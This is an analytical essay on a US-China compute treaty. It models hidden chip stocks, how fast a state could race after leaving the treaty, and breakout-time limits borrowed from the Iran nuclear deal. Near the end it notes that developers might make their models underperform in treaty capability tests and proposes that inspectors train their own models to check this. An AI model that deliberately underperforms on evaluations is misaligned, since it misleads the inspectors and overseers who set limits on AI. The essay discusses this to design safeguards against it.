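A law requiring a president to consult Congress before leaving a treaty might delay a withdrawal by a few months. That delay would matter a great deal if the departing country needed years to build something dangerous, but very little if it needed days. How long it needs depends partly on when the pause began and how many chips exist when it leaves. Both factors also affect what a covert project could do.

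A simple model shows how. Its inputs are illustrative round numbers, though some of them are close to published estimates.

### How many chips inspectors can afford to miss

Suppose the world has C chips, measured in H100e, and dangerous training needs m of them. To be sure that nobody has hidden enough, inspectors must account for a share of at least

1 − m/C.

| World stock (H100e) | Share to account for if m is 1 million | Share to account for if m is 100,000 |
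|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 95% | 99.5% |
| 200 million | 99.5% | 99.95% |
| 2 billion | 99.95% | 99.995% |

A million H100e could carry out 10^28 operations in about nine and a half months. So 1 million is a reasonable value for m if dangerous training takes that much computation and inspectors would find the project within a year. If inspectors took four years to find it, 200,000 H100e would be enough. A long pause therefore lowers m even if nobody discovers a better algorithm.

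The formula is too strict in one respect, because it assumes that a single project holds every missing chip. Some would be in forgotten server rooms or with small smugglers. If the largest project had half of the missing chips, inspectors could safely miss twice as many.

An algorithm that cuts m tenfold makes the inspectors' job as much harder as a tenfold increase in the number of chips would. Both m and the number of chips are now changing quickly. If the number of chips grows 2.5-fold a year and m falls threefold, the share of chips that inspectors can safely miss shrinks by a factor of 7.5 each year. Starting from 5%, it would be 0.7% after one year and 0.09% after two.

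The world's stock of AI chips passed 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, so the easiest row of the table is no longer possible unless governments destroy chips. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected the stock to grow about threefold again during the year, to about 60 million. Later in the year it measured slightly slower growth, which implies about 50 million. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it would reach 200 million in mid-2028 and 2 billion in early 2031.

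Growth may slow before then. Epoch AI has argued that each tenfold increase in the compute a company owns adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. A company can rent chips almost immediately, but a large data centre takes one to three years to build and a new leading-edge chip factory takes four or five. Epoch AI calculated that this would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. If the same delay applied to the world's stock, each tenfold increase would take three and a half years instead of two and a half. The figures for 2026 show little sign of a slowdown so far.

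Algorithmic progress also limits how long any compute treaty can work. Astral Codex Ten warns that once university-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, no deal between countries that distrust each other can hold, because anyone could be hiding a few supercomputers. Suppose that point comes when m, starting from 1 million H100e, falls to 1,000. That would take a little over six years if algorithms improved threefold a year, and 17 years at the 50% a year that Rahman assumed for a world under MIRI's treaty.

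### Chips built before and after the treaty

Since inspectors can track new chips from the factory but have to search for old ones, it is better to calculate the hidden stock in two parts:

hidden chips = (share missing at signature × stock at signature) + (share that escapes afterwards × chips made afterwards).

A later pause can leave more compute hidden even if inspectors miss a smaller share of it. If governments sign when the world has 20 million H100e and 3% are missing, 600,000 H100e are hidden. If they wait until there are 200 million and 0.5% are missing, 1 million are hidden.

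The 3% is close to Epoch AI's estimate of past smuggling, and the 0.5% is the AI Futures Project's median for what China could divert before a deal. These estimates measure different things, so it is safer to consider both shares on both dates.

| Share missing at signature | Hidden chips if signed at 20 million | Hidden chips if signed at 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100,000 | 1 million |
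| 3% | 600,000 | 6 million |

Late signing leaves fewer hidden chips only if inspectors can cut the missing share more than tenfold in the meantime.

An early treaty can keep this advantage without stopping chip production, as long as the factories are secure. If the stock grew from 20 million to 200 million chips after signature and 0.1% of the new chips went missing, the hidden stock would rise from 600,000 to 780,000. If 0.5% went missing, it would rise to 1.5 million, more than the 1 million hidden under a late treaty with 0.5% missing. The hidden stock would be the same for both dates if about one new chip in 450 went missing.

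Old chips also fail. If a fifth of the hidden chips broke each year and the project could not replace them, 600,000 would fall to about 200,000 in five years. But the project would become weaker only if algorithms improved by less than 25% a year. At 50% a year, the surviving chips could do about two and a half times as much after five years as the full 600,000 could at the start. Whoever sets the date of a pause also has to decide whether to stop AI research, and that decision may matter more for covert training than the date.

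### How much faster a race would be

For overt withdrawal, the main question is how long the other members would have to respond. Davidson, in his essay for Forethought, starts from the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. In the Plan A scenario, compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033. That multiplies it by 125, which Davidson rounds to 100, or two tenfold increases. An explosion that began in 2033 would therefore run

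5 × 5 = 25 times

faster than one in 2030. Growth continues at the same rate for one more year and then slows to between 26% and 100% a year. With a middle value of 58%, the stock multiplies by roughly another 100 by 2040. There have then been four tenfold increases since 2030, and the explosion would run

5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times

faster, or roughly 600. At the two ends of the range for later growth, the answer would be about 240 or 1,600.

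The estimate of five is a guess, and Larsen's range runs from 3.5 to 8. A lower value is also possible. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model assumes that researchers with ten times the compute for experiments get only about 2.5 times as much done, because compute isn't the only thing they need. The next table applies each value to an explosion that would have taken one year in 2030.

| Speed-up from ten times the compute | Length of the explosion in 2033 | Length in 2040 |
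|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 58 days | 9 days |
| 3.5 | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 8 | 6 days | 2 hours |
| 10 | 4 days | 53 minutes |

The figures in hours and minutes are not literal predictions. They come from applying an estimate for one tenfold change to four in a row, and some experiments take a fixed time however many chips are available. But even in the top row, governments would have less than two months to respond in 2033.

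The calculation also gives a rough date when a growing stock becomes unsafe. Suppose governments need 30 days to confirm a withdrawal, agree on a response and carry it out. With the middle estimate, a one-year explosion shrinks to 30 days once the stock has grown about 36-fold. That growth would take a little over two years at the rate in Plan A and almost four years at the present rate.

A hardware freeze would stop this clock, but withdrawal would still be a threat. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e, and the five developers with the most compute were together probably using less than half of the world's supply. The rest ran smaller companies' models, video recommendations and other ordinary work. A US government that left a treaty and took over all 14 million H100e then in the country would have about eight times as much compute as OpenAI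 had. On the middle estimate, research would go more than four times as fast without any new chips.

### Early or late, frozen or growing

The table below combines the two halves of the model. An early pause begins at a world stock of 20 million H100e with 3% missing, and a late one at 200 million with 0.5% missing. If production continues, the stock grows tenfold after signature and 0.1% of the new chips go missing. An intelligence explosion would take a year with a world stock of 200 million H100e, and a departing state's share of the world stock stays the same.

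| Pause | World stock (H100e) | Hidden chips | Length of an explosion after a withdrawal | Greater threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, production frozen | 20 million | 600,000 | 5 years | Covert training |
| Early, production growing | 200 million | 780,000 | 1 year | Covert training at first, overt withdrawal later |
| Late, production frozen | 200 million | 1 million | 1 year | Overt withdrawal at first, covert training later |
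| Late, production growing | 2 billion | 2.8 million | 10 weeks | Overt withdrawal |

With an early pause and frozen production, a state that left openly would face years of work that its rivals would see. They could impose sanctions, cut off its supplies or restart their own projects. A covert project is more worrying because nobody would be responding to it. It could also use 3% of the world's compute, by far the largest share in the table. Both threats are still smaller here than in the other three cases, and covert training is the larger of the two mainly because withdrawal would be so slow. This case is close to MIRI's plan with the optional cap on chip production in force, and the result fits MIRI's emphasis on hidden projects.

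If production continues after an early pause, the hidden stock barely changes, but the declared stock grows tenfold. After several years, the declared chips would be the main problem, even if negotiators had written the treaty with smelters in mind. The model cannot give the year when withdrawal becomes a bigger threat than covert training, because it doesn't include the chance that a state will want to leave.

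A late pause with frozen production resembles Davidson's alternative. The largest members could already start an intelligence explosion with their declared chips when they sign, so withdrawal is the more urgent danger. The freeze keeps that danger from growing through hardware. A covert project with a million chips gains from every month it stays hidden and every algorithm that leaks. It may need better algorithms to succeed, whereas a departing state would benefit from them but had enough chips from the start.

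Plan A is a late pause with growing chip production. It has the most hidden chips of the four cases, but they are only about one in 700 of the total. The rest are at declared sites, and a departing state could start using its share for forbidden research within hours. Withdrawal therefore looks like the larger threat, which is consistent with the AI Futures Project's estimates of a 50% chance of breakdown and a 20% chance that a covert project overtakes the lawful ones.

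The results depend most on the share of new chips that escape and the speed of algorithmic progress. If 1% of new chips escaped, a late pause with growing production would leave 19 million hidden chips, and covert training could easily be the greater threat in that case too.

### How far away the danger is

A state that left an early treaty would have to build AI systems good enough to take over AI research before it could begin an intelligence explosion, whereas in the model it is ready to begin one at once. The further away those systems are when the pause begins, the more time everyone else has to respond.

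The AI Futures Project's forecasting model can estimate this. One of its milestones is the automated coder, an AI that could do all the coding work of a leading AI company. The group ran the model three times using Kokotajlo's assumptions, once with normal growth in compute and twice with growth stopping on a set date.

| When compute stops growing | Automated coder arrives | Time from there to superintelligence |
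|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 16 months |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | More than 5 years |

A halt to compute growth in 2027 delays the automated coder by nine years, while a halt in 2029 delays it by only one. The later halt has less effect because existing chips keep running, and by 2029 developers would already have almost all the compute they needed to finish the coder.

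A rough calculation explains the delay. In the model, compute for experiments grows two- to threefold a year and accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort, with more researchers accounting for the rest. When compute stops growing, algorithmic progress therefore slows to about half its normal speed on average over the following decade. Algorithms produce about half of all AI progress, and the other half comes from larger training runs, which also stop growing. Overall progress therefore falls to about a quarter of its normal speed, so the progress that would have taken three years, from 2027 to 2030, takes twelve.

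This is the best quantitative argument for an early halt, and it doesn't depend on a ban on research. But it comes from a model whose main inputs are interviews, surveys and its builders' judgement. One sceptic thinks the world already has enough chips for AI far beyond human ability, and that ending all chip production would slow progress by a factor of 1.3 to 3. At that rate, progress that would otherwise take three years would take about four to nine.

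The date of the automated coder matters even more. If AI could do all the coding by 2028, a 2027 halt would come about a year before that point, like the 2029 halt in the model, and might also gain only about a year. One Plan A author thinks covert projects would be much more worrying if a deal began after automated coding arrived, because a hidden project could then use its own AI systems to do research. This author is fairly comfortable with starting a year before that point but would prefer to start sooner.

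### Whether to wait for better monitoring

Inspectors do not yet have the instruments they would want. Astral Codex Ten expects equipment for monitoring declared sites to take another year or two. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) bring together Chinese and Western researchers to explore what the two countries could verify jointly and where the limits are. As recently as late November 2026, when the paper was published, experts were still working out what a monitoring system could look like.

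Waiting would help less than it seems, because the equipment is for declared sites and the missing chips are elsewhere. Inspectors need a good census to find those chips, and a census gets harder as sales continue. If the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, a two-year wait multiplies it by about six. Inspectors would have to cut the missing share by the same factor to keep the hidden stock from growing.

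Crude checks can also work well at first. One proposal is to remove the fast network equipment that links the racks of chips in a large training run. Inspectors could see that it was gone while learning almost nothing about a company's models. The operator could still use the chips to run small experiments and look for better algorithms, so the check would become less useful each year. It might stay useful long enough for engineers to finish a better one.

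Inspectors would also have far more help once a treaty existed. One analyst estimates that fewer than 100 people work full-time on verifying frontier AI, and would not be surprised if an emergency agreement multiplied that number by 100 to 1,000. Plan A predicts that later inventions, such as reliable lie detectors, will make it possible to be very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. Inspectors could use those inventions whichever year the treaty began, so they are a poor reason to delay signing.

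### What newer systems can teach

The best argument for a later pause is that researchers learn about dangerous AI partly by building systems that resemble it. A co-author of Plan A gives the example of a long slowdown before the transformer was invented, when safety researchers might have spent years on systems that nobody would go on to use. The co-author also thinks making superintelligence safe could take hundreds or thousands of years of research at human speed, which would be practical only with help from very capable AIs. If so, a pause that comes too soon could use up political support and achieve little.

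How much researchers have learned from frontier systems so far is disputed. One supporter of a deal is glad that nobody paused between 2022 and 2025, because people benefited from the new models and learned how advanced AI behaves, but thinks the risk of waiting will soon outweigh the lessons. A critic replies that most of the good safety research of the past year used smaller or older models, and would rather have stopped in 2023. If researchers are still making discoveries with models from two years ago, they have plenty to study during a pause that begins now. They would eventually run out, and a treaty with no way to approve new systems would then hold them back.

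Astral Codex Ten points out that delaying advanced AI also leaves the world without its help against pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers for longer. This affects how long a pause should last more than when it should start, and Scott Alexander thinks it is a reason to limit a pause to decades at most.

### When governments might agree

A late pause may be the only one that governments would accept. One of Plan A's authors thinks a deal will become more feasible as AI has larger effects on the world, though by then it may be too late. Little in the diplomacy of 2026 suggests that an early pause is near. Three days before the Washington summit, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely, but saw a possible opening to cooperate on the most dangerous risks. The summit's outcome roughly matched this forecast. Besides the channel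 for AI incidents, the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News.

Negotiations also take time, so a treaty could easily come late even if talks started early. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to come into force. If talks on a compute treaty began when the world had 20 million H100e, and the treaty took equally long to come into force, growth of 2.5-fold a year would bring the stock to 2 billion before the first inspection. With the longer lead times that Epoch AI describes, the stock would still be over 500 million.

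They could avoid this by stopping first and settling the details afterwards. Some supporters of a deal expect it to come out of an emergency like the Cuban missile crisis, which lasted 13 days, and want officials to have a simple interim agreement ready. One also argues that pausing at once is easier than promising to pause later, since a promise requires everyone to recognise the right moment.

The AI Futures Project now also favours stopping early, although the deal in its scenario takes full effect only around 2030. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, which would buy time and show China that the United States was serious. American officials would then try very hard to negotiate something like Plan A or MIRI's treaty. If China still seemed determined to race,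 the United States would resume development, but as slowly as it could without losing.

Lifland was answering Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who considers a pause infeasible and undesirable and believes that companies can build AI safely. Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align a superintelligence. He thinks this will require many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States could manage alone without losing its lead over China. By one estimate, China would need 10 to 14 months to reach the point where American companies stopped, so American negotiators would have about a year to get a deal before the United States lost its lead.

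## What negotiators should change when the threat changes

Governments that sign a treaty in a hurry will have to guess how many chips are hidden, how fast a defector could race and how quickly algorithms will improve. Some of these guesses will be wrong, so negotiators can prepare by deciding in advance which terms to change when an assumption changes. The right change depends on the threat, since extra inspectors would not stop a member from openly building more data centres, and a cap on chip production would not help find hidden chips.

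| What governments learn | Terms to change | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| More chips may be hidden | More inspections, an amnesty for late declarations, whistleblower rewards, lower cluster limits | Foreign inspectors see more secrets, and honest owners have more paperwork |
| A state that withdrew would reach danger sooner | A cap on chip production, idle chips disabled or moved abroad, longer notice, responses agreed in advance | Ordinary users get less compute, and a false alarm could cause a crisis |
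| Algorithms are improving faster | Lower training thresholds and cluster limits | The treaty forbids more harmless work |

### If more chips may be hidden

An amnesty is the cheapest first step. It would let owners declare chips after the deadline without punishment, and would appeal most to people who never planned to train anything forbidden, such as a reseller with smuggled stock. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could also buy chips or offer cheap electricity to owners who move them to a monitored site. A state with a covert project would ignore the offer, but inspectors would have fewer harmless undeclared chips to sort through. Governments should offer the amnesty only once, because owners who expected another one would wait for it.

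Whistleblowers could expose the projects that an amnesty misses. The MIRI draft would cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped them from reporting a violation, and members would offer them and their families asylum. The draft does not include a reward, because governments might see it as paying their citizens to betray their country. If evidence of hidden chips mounted, a reward would probably be worth offending those governments. Even $10 million would be small compared with the $3.4 billion original price of a hundred thousand H100s.

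Lowering the cluster limit should come later. Scher and colleagues say it might have to fall from 16 H100e to 8, the number of chips in one standard server. A lower limit would help if developers had learned to train well across many small sites, but it would not help inspectors find 60,000 chips in a smelter, which are illegal under either limit. *Is a pause enforceable?* (Otto and Koopmanschap, 2026) suggests that every such policy may have a breakdown point, a size below which governments can no longer enforce it. A limit below that point would burden honest owners and barely affect those who cheat.

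### If a withdrawal would be faster

Besides making the MIRI draft's optional cap on chip production binding, negotiators who fear withdrawal need to deal with members' idle chips. Switching them off achieves little, because a departing state could switch them on again within hours. Inspectors could instead remove the networking equipment and store it in another country, or members could move the chips themselves abroad.

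Moving chips around can make inspection harder. The MIRI draft lets the treaty's technical body tell members to gather their chips into fewer places, where they are easier to watch and disable. Negotiators can keep inspection manageable and still spread chips over several countries by allowing only a few large sites, located in different countries.

An amnesty creates another conflict, because every hidden chip a state declares adds to the declared stock it could use if it left the treaty. Chips declared late should therefore count towards the cap, and any surplus should be disabled.

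Capping lawful chips also makes hidden ones a larger share of the total, which is why Plan A favors letting the lawful stock grow. If both threats increased at once, negotiators should ask which project would finish first. A covert project with 500,000 H100e would need 19 months to carry out 10^28 operations, while a departing state with 3 million would need about three months, so on those numbers the cap is more urgent.

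A longer notice period would help only if the departing state could not train during it. The treaty could start the period on the day inspectors confirm that the state's chips are disabled, so a state that kept its chips running would never complete its notice. The drawback is that members with a good reason to leave would also have to disable their chips first.

Members should also agree in advance how they would respond, so that they don't spend the breakout time arguing. They could make the reversible steps automatic, such as stopping chip deliveries and closing shared data centres to the departing state. Governments should still have to decide separately on sabotage or force, because a broken sensor might have caused the alarm.

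### If algorithms improve

Compute thresholds need regular updating, as LawAI noted in its comments on a draft California report about frontier AI. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the MIRI draft's ban at 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 3 × 10^23 after one year and 10^23 after two to give the same protection. After a little over four years it would reach 10^22, the level below which the draft lets anyone train without asking permission.

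Each cut to the threshold would also make large declared sites harder to inspect. Amazon's site in Indiana could pass a threshold of 10^23 FLOP in six minutes. A lower threshold therefore needs faster monitoring, and governments should not announce a threshold that inspectors cannot check.

### Setting every limit by breakout time

A proposal published shortly before the Washington summit would replace these separate decisions with a single target. Governments would set the limits so that a skilled and well-funded defector always needed at least two to three years to go from permitted to dangerous AI, an interval called the breakout time. An AI counts as dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or can help someone carry out a biological attack. Under the proposal, a true breakout time of one year would be enough to give slow institutions a chance to react, but the target is longer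 because the estimates could easily be wrong.

Governments could meet the target in several ways. They might allow a more capable model and fewer chips, or a less capable model and twice as many. For a single training run, the basic calculation is

breakout time = computation needed ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip).

The table turns this around to give the most chips a state could have. It uses the same chip speed as the earlier examples.

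| Computation needed for a dangerous model | Limit for one year | Limit for two years | Limit for three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^28 FLOP | 790,000 H100e | 400,000 | 260,000 |
| 10^29 FLOP | 7.9 million | 4 million | 2.6 million |
| 10^30 FLOP | 79 million | 40 million | 26 million |

The United States had the equivalent of about 14 million H100s at the end of 2025. If training a dangerous model took 10^28 FLOP, a two-year target would have required the country to disable 97% of that stock. If training took 10^30 FLOP, the country could have almost tripled its stock. Nobody knows which figure is right, so a government could support a cap in principle and still reject any particular one.

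The calculation also assumes that the defector's algorithms don't improve during the breakout. If they improve threefold a year and the defector can apply each improvement as it goes, a nominal breakout time of two years shrinks to about 13 months, and one of three years to 16 months. These shorter times support the proposal's large safety margin.

Reaching the target may already require giving something up. The proposal would destroy the strongest existing models, including GPT-6, because its author thinks companies are only one or two years from AI that can improve itself. That would set developers back, but only to the level of the best freely available models, which the author estimates are six to eight months behind. Inspectors also could never be sure that a government had not kept a copy. Checking that chips are disabled is much easier.

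### How the Iran deal used a one-year target

The idea comes from the 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six other countries, known as the JCPOA. *Coming Up Short* explains that the agreement's limits were based on "fissile material breakout time", the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one weapon. Before the deal, breakout time was two or three months, and the negotiators wanted at least a year.

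The negotiators reached the one-year target by combining several limits. Iran could enrich uranium with only about 5,000 centrifuges, keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium and enrich it no further than 3.67%, while weapons need about 90%. Common Dreams' *Iran won upfront sanctions relief potential snags* (2015) describes an American statement that for ten years Iran's research on better centrifuges would also have to be consistent with that target. In a compute treaty, chips would take the place of centrifuges, trained models the place of enriched uranium, and algorithms the place of centrifuge research.

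The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying. About a year later, Iran began to exceed the deal's limits one at a time. New enrichment at Fordow, an underground site that Iran had once kept secret, caused the most alarm, as Brookings' *Averting a new Iranian nuclear crisis* recounts. But Fordow could hold few centrifuges, so it added little to what Iran could produce at its main plant. A breakout estimate is useful in such cases because it lets governments rank violations by how much each one shortens the time needed to produce enough material for a bomb.

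By 2021 Iran had installed more than a thousand advanced centrifuges and could conceivably have produced a weapon's worth of material in a few months, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021). It had also gained knowledge that no new agreement could take away, including, according to the Arms Control Association (2024), how to enrich uranium to 60%. *Coming Up Short* calculates that even if Iran gave up all its enriched uranium and installed centrifuges, a new deal could not add as much breakout time as the old one did. Similarly, if a compute treaty collapsed and members then spent a few years improving their algorithms, removing the chips afterwards would not restore the old breakout time.

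The American exit also shows that a breakout target protects against only some kinds of failure. The negotiators had calculated what Iran could do if it left, but they had no comparable protection against a departure by the United States, which had accepted no limits on its own nuclear programme. Negotiators of a compute treaty would need a breakout estimate for every large member, including those that wrote the rules.

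### How the sanctions came back

The JCPOA had an unusual way to punish violations, called snapback. Once a participant triggered it, the old United Nations sanctions returned automatically after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so none could use its veto to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and the sanctions returned a month later.

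Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China can block a penalty by refusing to agree to it. Negotiators would do well to make certain privileges, such as buying new chips, lapse after a serious breach unless both countries vote to restore them.

The JCPOA's timetable for resolving disputes would not suit an AI treaty. Disputes went first to a Joint Commission of the participants, and the full process could take about 65 days. That is reasonable when breakout takes a year, but if it took three months, governments would have only about a month left when the penalty began.

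Snapback also depended on governments being willing to use it, and the three European countries waited until Iran had been breaking the limits for six years. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, argues that this hesitation made the sanctions effectively irrelevant. It also criticises the deal for putting expiry dates on many of Iran's limits. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) had warned that once the limits ended, Iran might be able to make a few weapons fairly quickly. The snapback power was due to expire in October 2025, which helps explain when the Europeans acted. In a compute treaty, it would be better to relax limits once governments had met agreed conditions than on a date chosen years earlier.

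The negotiators also didn't specify which rights a country keeps after it leaves. In 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback itself, and most of the Security Council replied that it had given up that right by leaving. A treaty should state which rights a former member keeps.

### Where the comparison with uranium fails

A capable AI can help to build its successor, so a defector could speed up as it went, and the last part of the work might take much less time than the first. Uranium enrichment is a little like this, because most of the effort goes into the early stages. But enriched uranium does not help anyone to build centrifuges, and physicists can calculate the effort of enrichment in advance.

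Inspectors can also weigh uranium, and experts broadly agree on how much a bomb needs, but there is no such figure for AI. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, thinks some dangerous changes could take hours, minutes or even seconds, though the most dangerous might take months. Officials could give an estimate of 24 months when the plausible range is six months to ten years.

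Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, also points to a problem that good inspectors could not solve. Nobody seriously doubted the nuclear inspectors' main findings in Iran, but the United States and Israel still disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. Similarly, inspectors might count every chip in a data centre but miss that a company had switched off an important safety feature to speed up its research.

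The comparison with nuclear materials is more encouraging on supply. Brundage thinks chips are much easier to monitor, because so few companies can make them. Breakout time is therefore a sensible planning figure for a compute treaty, provided governments publish the range of estimates as well as the central estimate.

### A deal made in a crisis

Governments might have only weeks to reach an agreement, with no time for such estimates. One plan for this situation has three stages. In the first two to four weeks, the president decides what to do and officials negotiate an interim deal. That deal is meant to give governments about three months to spend heavily on verification and negotiate a durable agreement. They wait until much later to consider whether anyone can build superintelligence safely.

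American companies would also sign a charter setting out what they would not do and how they would check one another. The US government could start with the charter before China agreed to anything, though it would not want to give up much of its lead.

Inspectors would have to use methods that governments already trust. They could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* also proposes placing inspectors alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, where they could ask questions and examine equipment. Satellites and spies would look for undeclared sites.

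These methods suit simple rules. Harack and colleagues make deliberately pessimistic assumptions and conclude that governments could not yet verify detailed rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. An interim deal should therefore require things an inspector can see, such as disconnected network cables and halls that stay empty. It should also stop members from installing new chips. At the recent rate of growth, the world's stock would otherwise increase by about a quarter in three months.

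Over such a short period, hidden chips are the smaller problem. A covert project with 500,000 H100e could carry out about 1.6 × 10^27 operations in three months, a sixth of the way to 10^28. If governments kept renewing the interim deal, the same project would eventually reach 10^28. So the first deal can concentrate on large declared sites, but each renewal should require progress on finding the rest. The first renewal might depend on a full register of sites above 10,000 H100e, and the second on a full register of sites above 1,000.

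Scher and colleagues describe a slower route in which the United States and China begin with joint declarations, set up secure lines between officials and exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems, then agree to binding limits later. In a crisis, the limits would come first, but steps taken beforehand would still make an interim deal easier. IFP recommends using the existing American dialogue with China to prepare verification measures now.

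### First example: a million missing chips

Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10^28 FLOP, and that inspectors comparing factory records with the members' first registers cannot account for a million H100e. Together, those chips could finish the training run in nine and a half months.

A gap of this size would not be surprising at the first count, because about a million chips sold by the end of 2025 might have no traceable owner. The treaty should offer an amnesty to owners who come forward. If they declared 700,000 of the chips, even a project that held all the others would take more than two and a half years. Inspectors could then use rewards and challenge inspections to look for the remaining 300,000, while the technical body decided how many of the newly declared chips could run under the cap.

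Suppose instead that a million chips disappear from one member's declared sites between two counts 90 days apart. By the second count, the chips could have done almost a third of the training run, leaving about six and a half months. The member is in breach because it gave no notice of a transfer, and an amnesty would only give it more time. Under the MIRI draft's deadlines, inspectors could be inside a suspected site within about a week, unless the United States or China vetoed the visit.

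Negotiators should remove the veto for this case. They could agree that a shortfall above a certain size, perhaps 50,000 H100e, automatically triggers inspections at sites with enough electricity to run the chips. Lowering the training threshold would not help, because the project would be illegal under any threshold.

### Second example: a member doubles its declared compute

In this example, a dangerous model takes 10^29 FLOP to train, and a member increases its declared stock from 3 million to 6 million H100e. Its breakout time falls from 32 months to 16, even though it reports every chip and admits every inspector.

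More inspections would find nothing wrong. Under the MIRI draft, the member may not have broken any rule, because chip sales between members have a presumption of approval and the production cap is optional. But under a two-year target, the member could keep only 4 million H100e ready for use and would have to disable the other 2 million or place them in a country where it could not easily recover them.

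Those 2 million H100e would have cost about $68 billion at the H100's original price, so the member would resist giving them up. Its rivals would probably want to double their own stocks, which would preserve the balance but halve the time everyone has to respond. The treaty should therefore test large purchases when a member orders the chips, before anyone has paid for them or built the data centre.

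If a dangerous training run took 10^29 FLOP, the million missing chips in the first example would need almost eight years to complete it. Governments that disagree about how much computation is dangerous would therefore disagree about which of the two events was an emergency.

### Keeping adjustable limits from becoming the dispute

A treaty with fixed limits would soon be out of date, but each adjustment gives members something new to fight over. Friedman lists who sets the capability thresholds as one of the disputes over relative power. A lower chip limit would make the United States give up more chips than China, because it has more of them. Either government could exaggerate a danger to hurt its rival, or play one down to protect its own companies.

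Reviews also have to be frequent. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a threshold left unchanged for the three years between the MIRI draft's review conferences would become 27 times too high. With quarterly reviews, it would be about a third too high at most. Changes in between would last only if both the United States and China agreed.

The Chemical Weapons Convention separates amendments from technical changes, which are easier to approve. A compute treaty needs the same distinction because major treaties are very hard to amend. Governments have never amended the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example. A compute treaty should put its numbers in a technical annex and the rule for changing them in the main text.

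That rule should depend on evidence that both sides agreed to in advance. IFP proposes thresholds of this kind for AI systems that do AI research. If a system passed one, companies would move computing power and staff towards serving customers or making further automation safer. IFP suggests that concrete thresholds could help people compromise when they disagree mainly about what will happen. Someone who expects slow progress gives up little by accepting a limit that applies only if progress is fast.

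The MIRI draft already lets the technical body test models trained below the ban's compute threshold to see how much capability developers now get from a given amount of computation. Developers might make their models perform badly in these tests, so inspectors should also train some models themselves. The results could go into a regular public report. In testimony to the US Senate about the Iran deal, Albright (2015) recommended quarterly figures on Iran's uranium stocks and precise updates on its breakout time.

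To turn disputed evidence into a single estimate of breakout time, the United States and China could each appoint two assessors, and those four would choose a fifth. The treaty would use the median of their five estimates. If the estimates were 10, 14, 26, 30 and 34 months, the official figure would be 26. It would still be 26 if the two lowest estimates were one and two months instead, so nobody could gain much by exaggerating.

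If the median fell below the target, the limits would tighten automatically by an amount set in the annex, and both governments would have to agree before loosening them again. Negotiators could allow no more than one automatic cut a quarter, to give companies time to adjust. The choice of the fifth assessor might then become the main dispute. To prevent a deadlock, the treaty could require that assessor to be drawn at random from a list both governments approved at signing.
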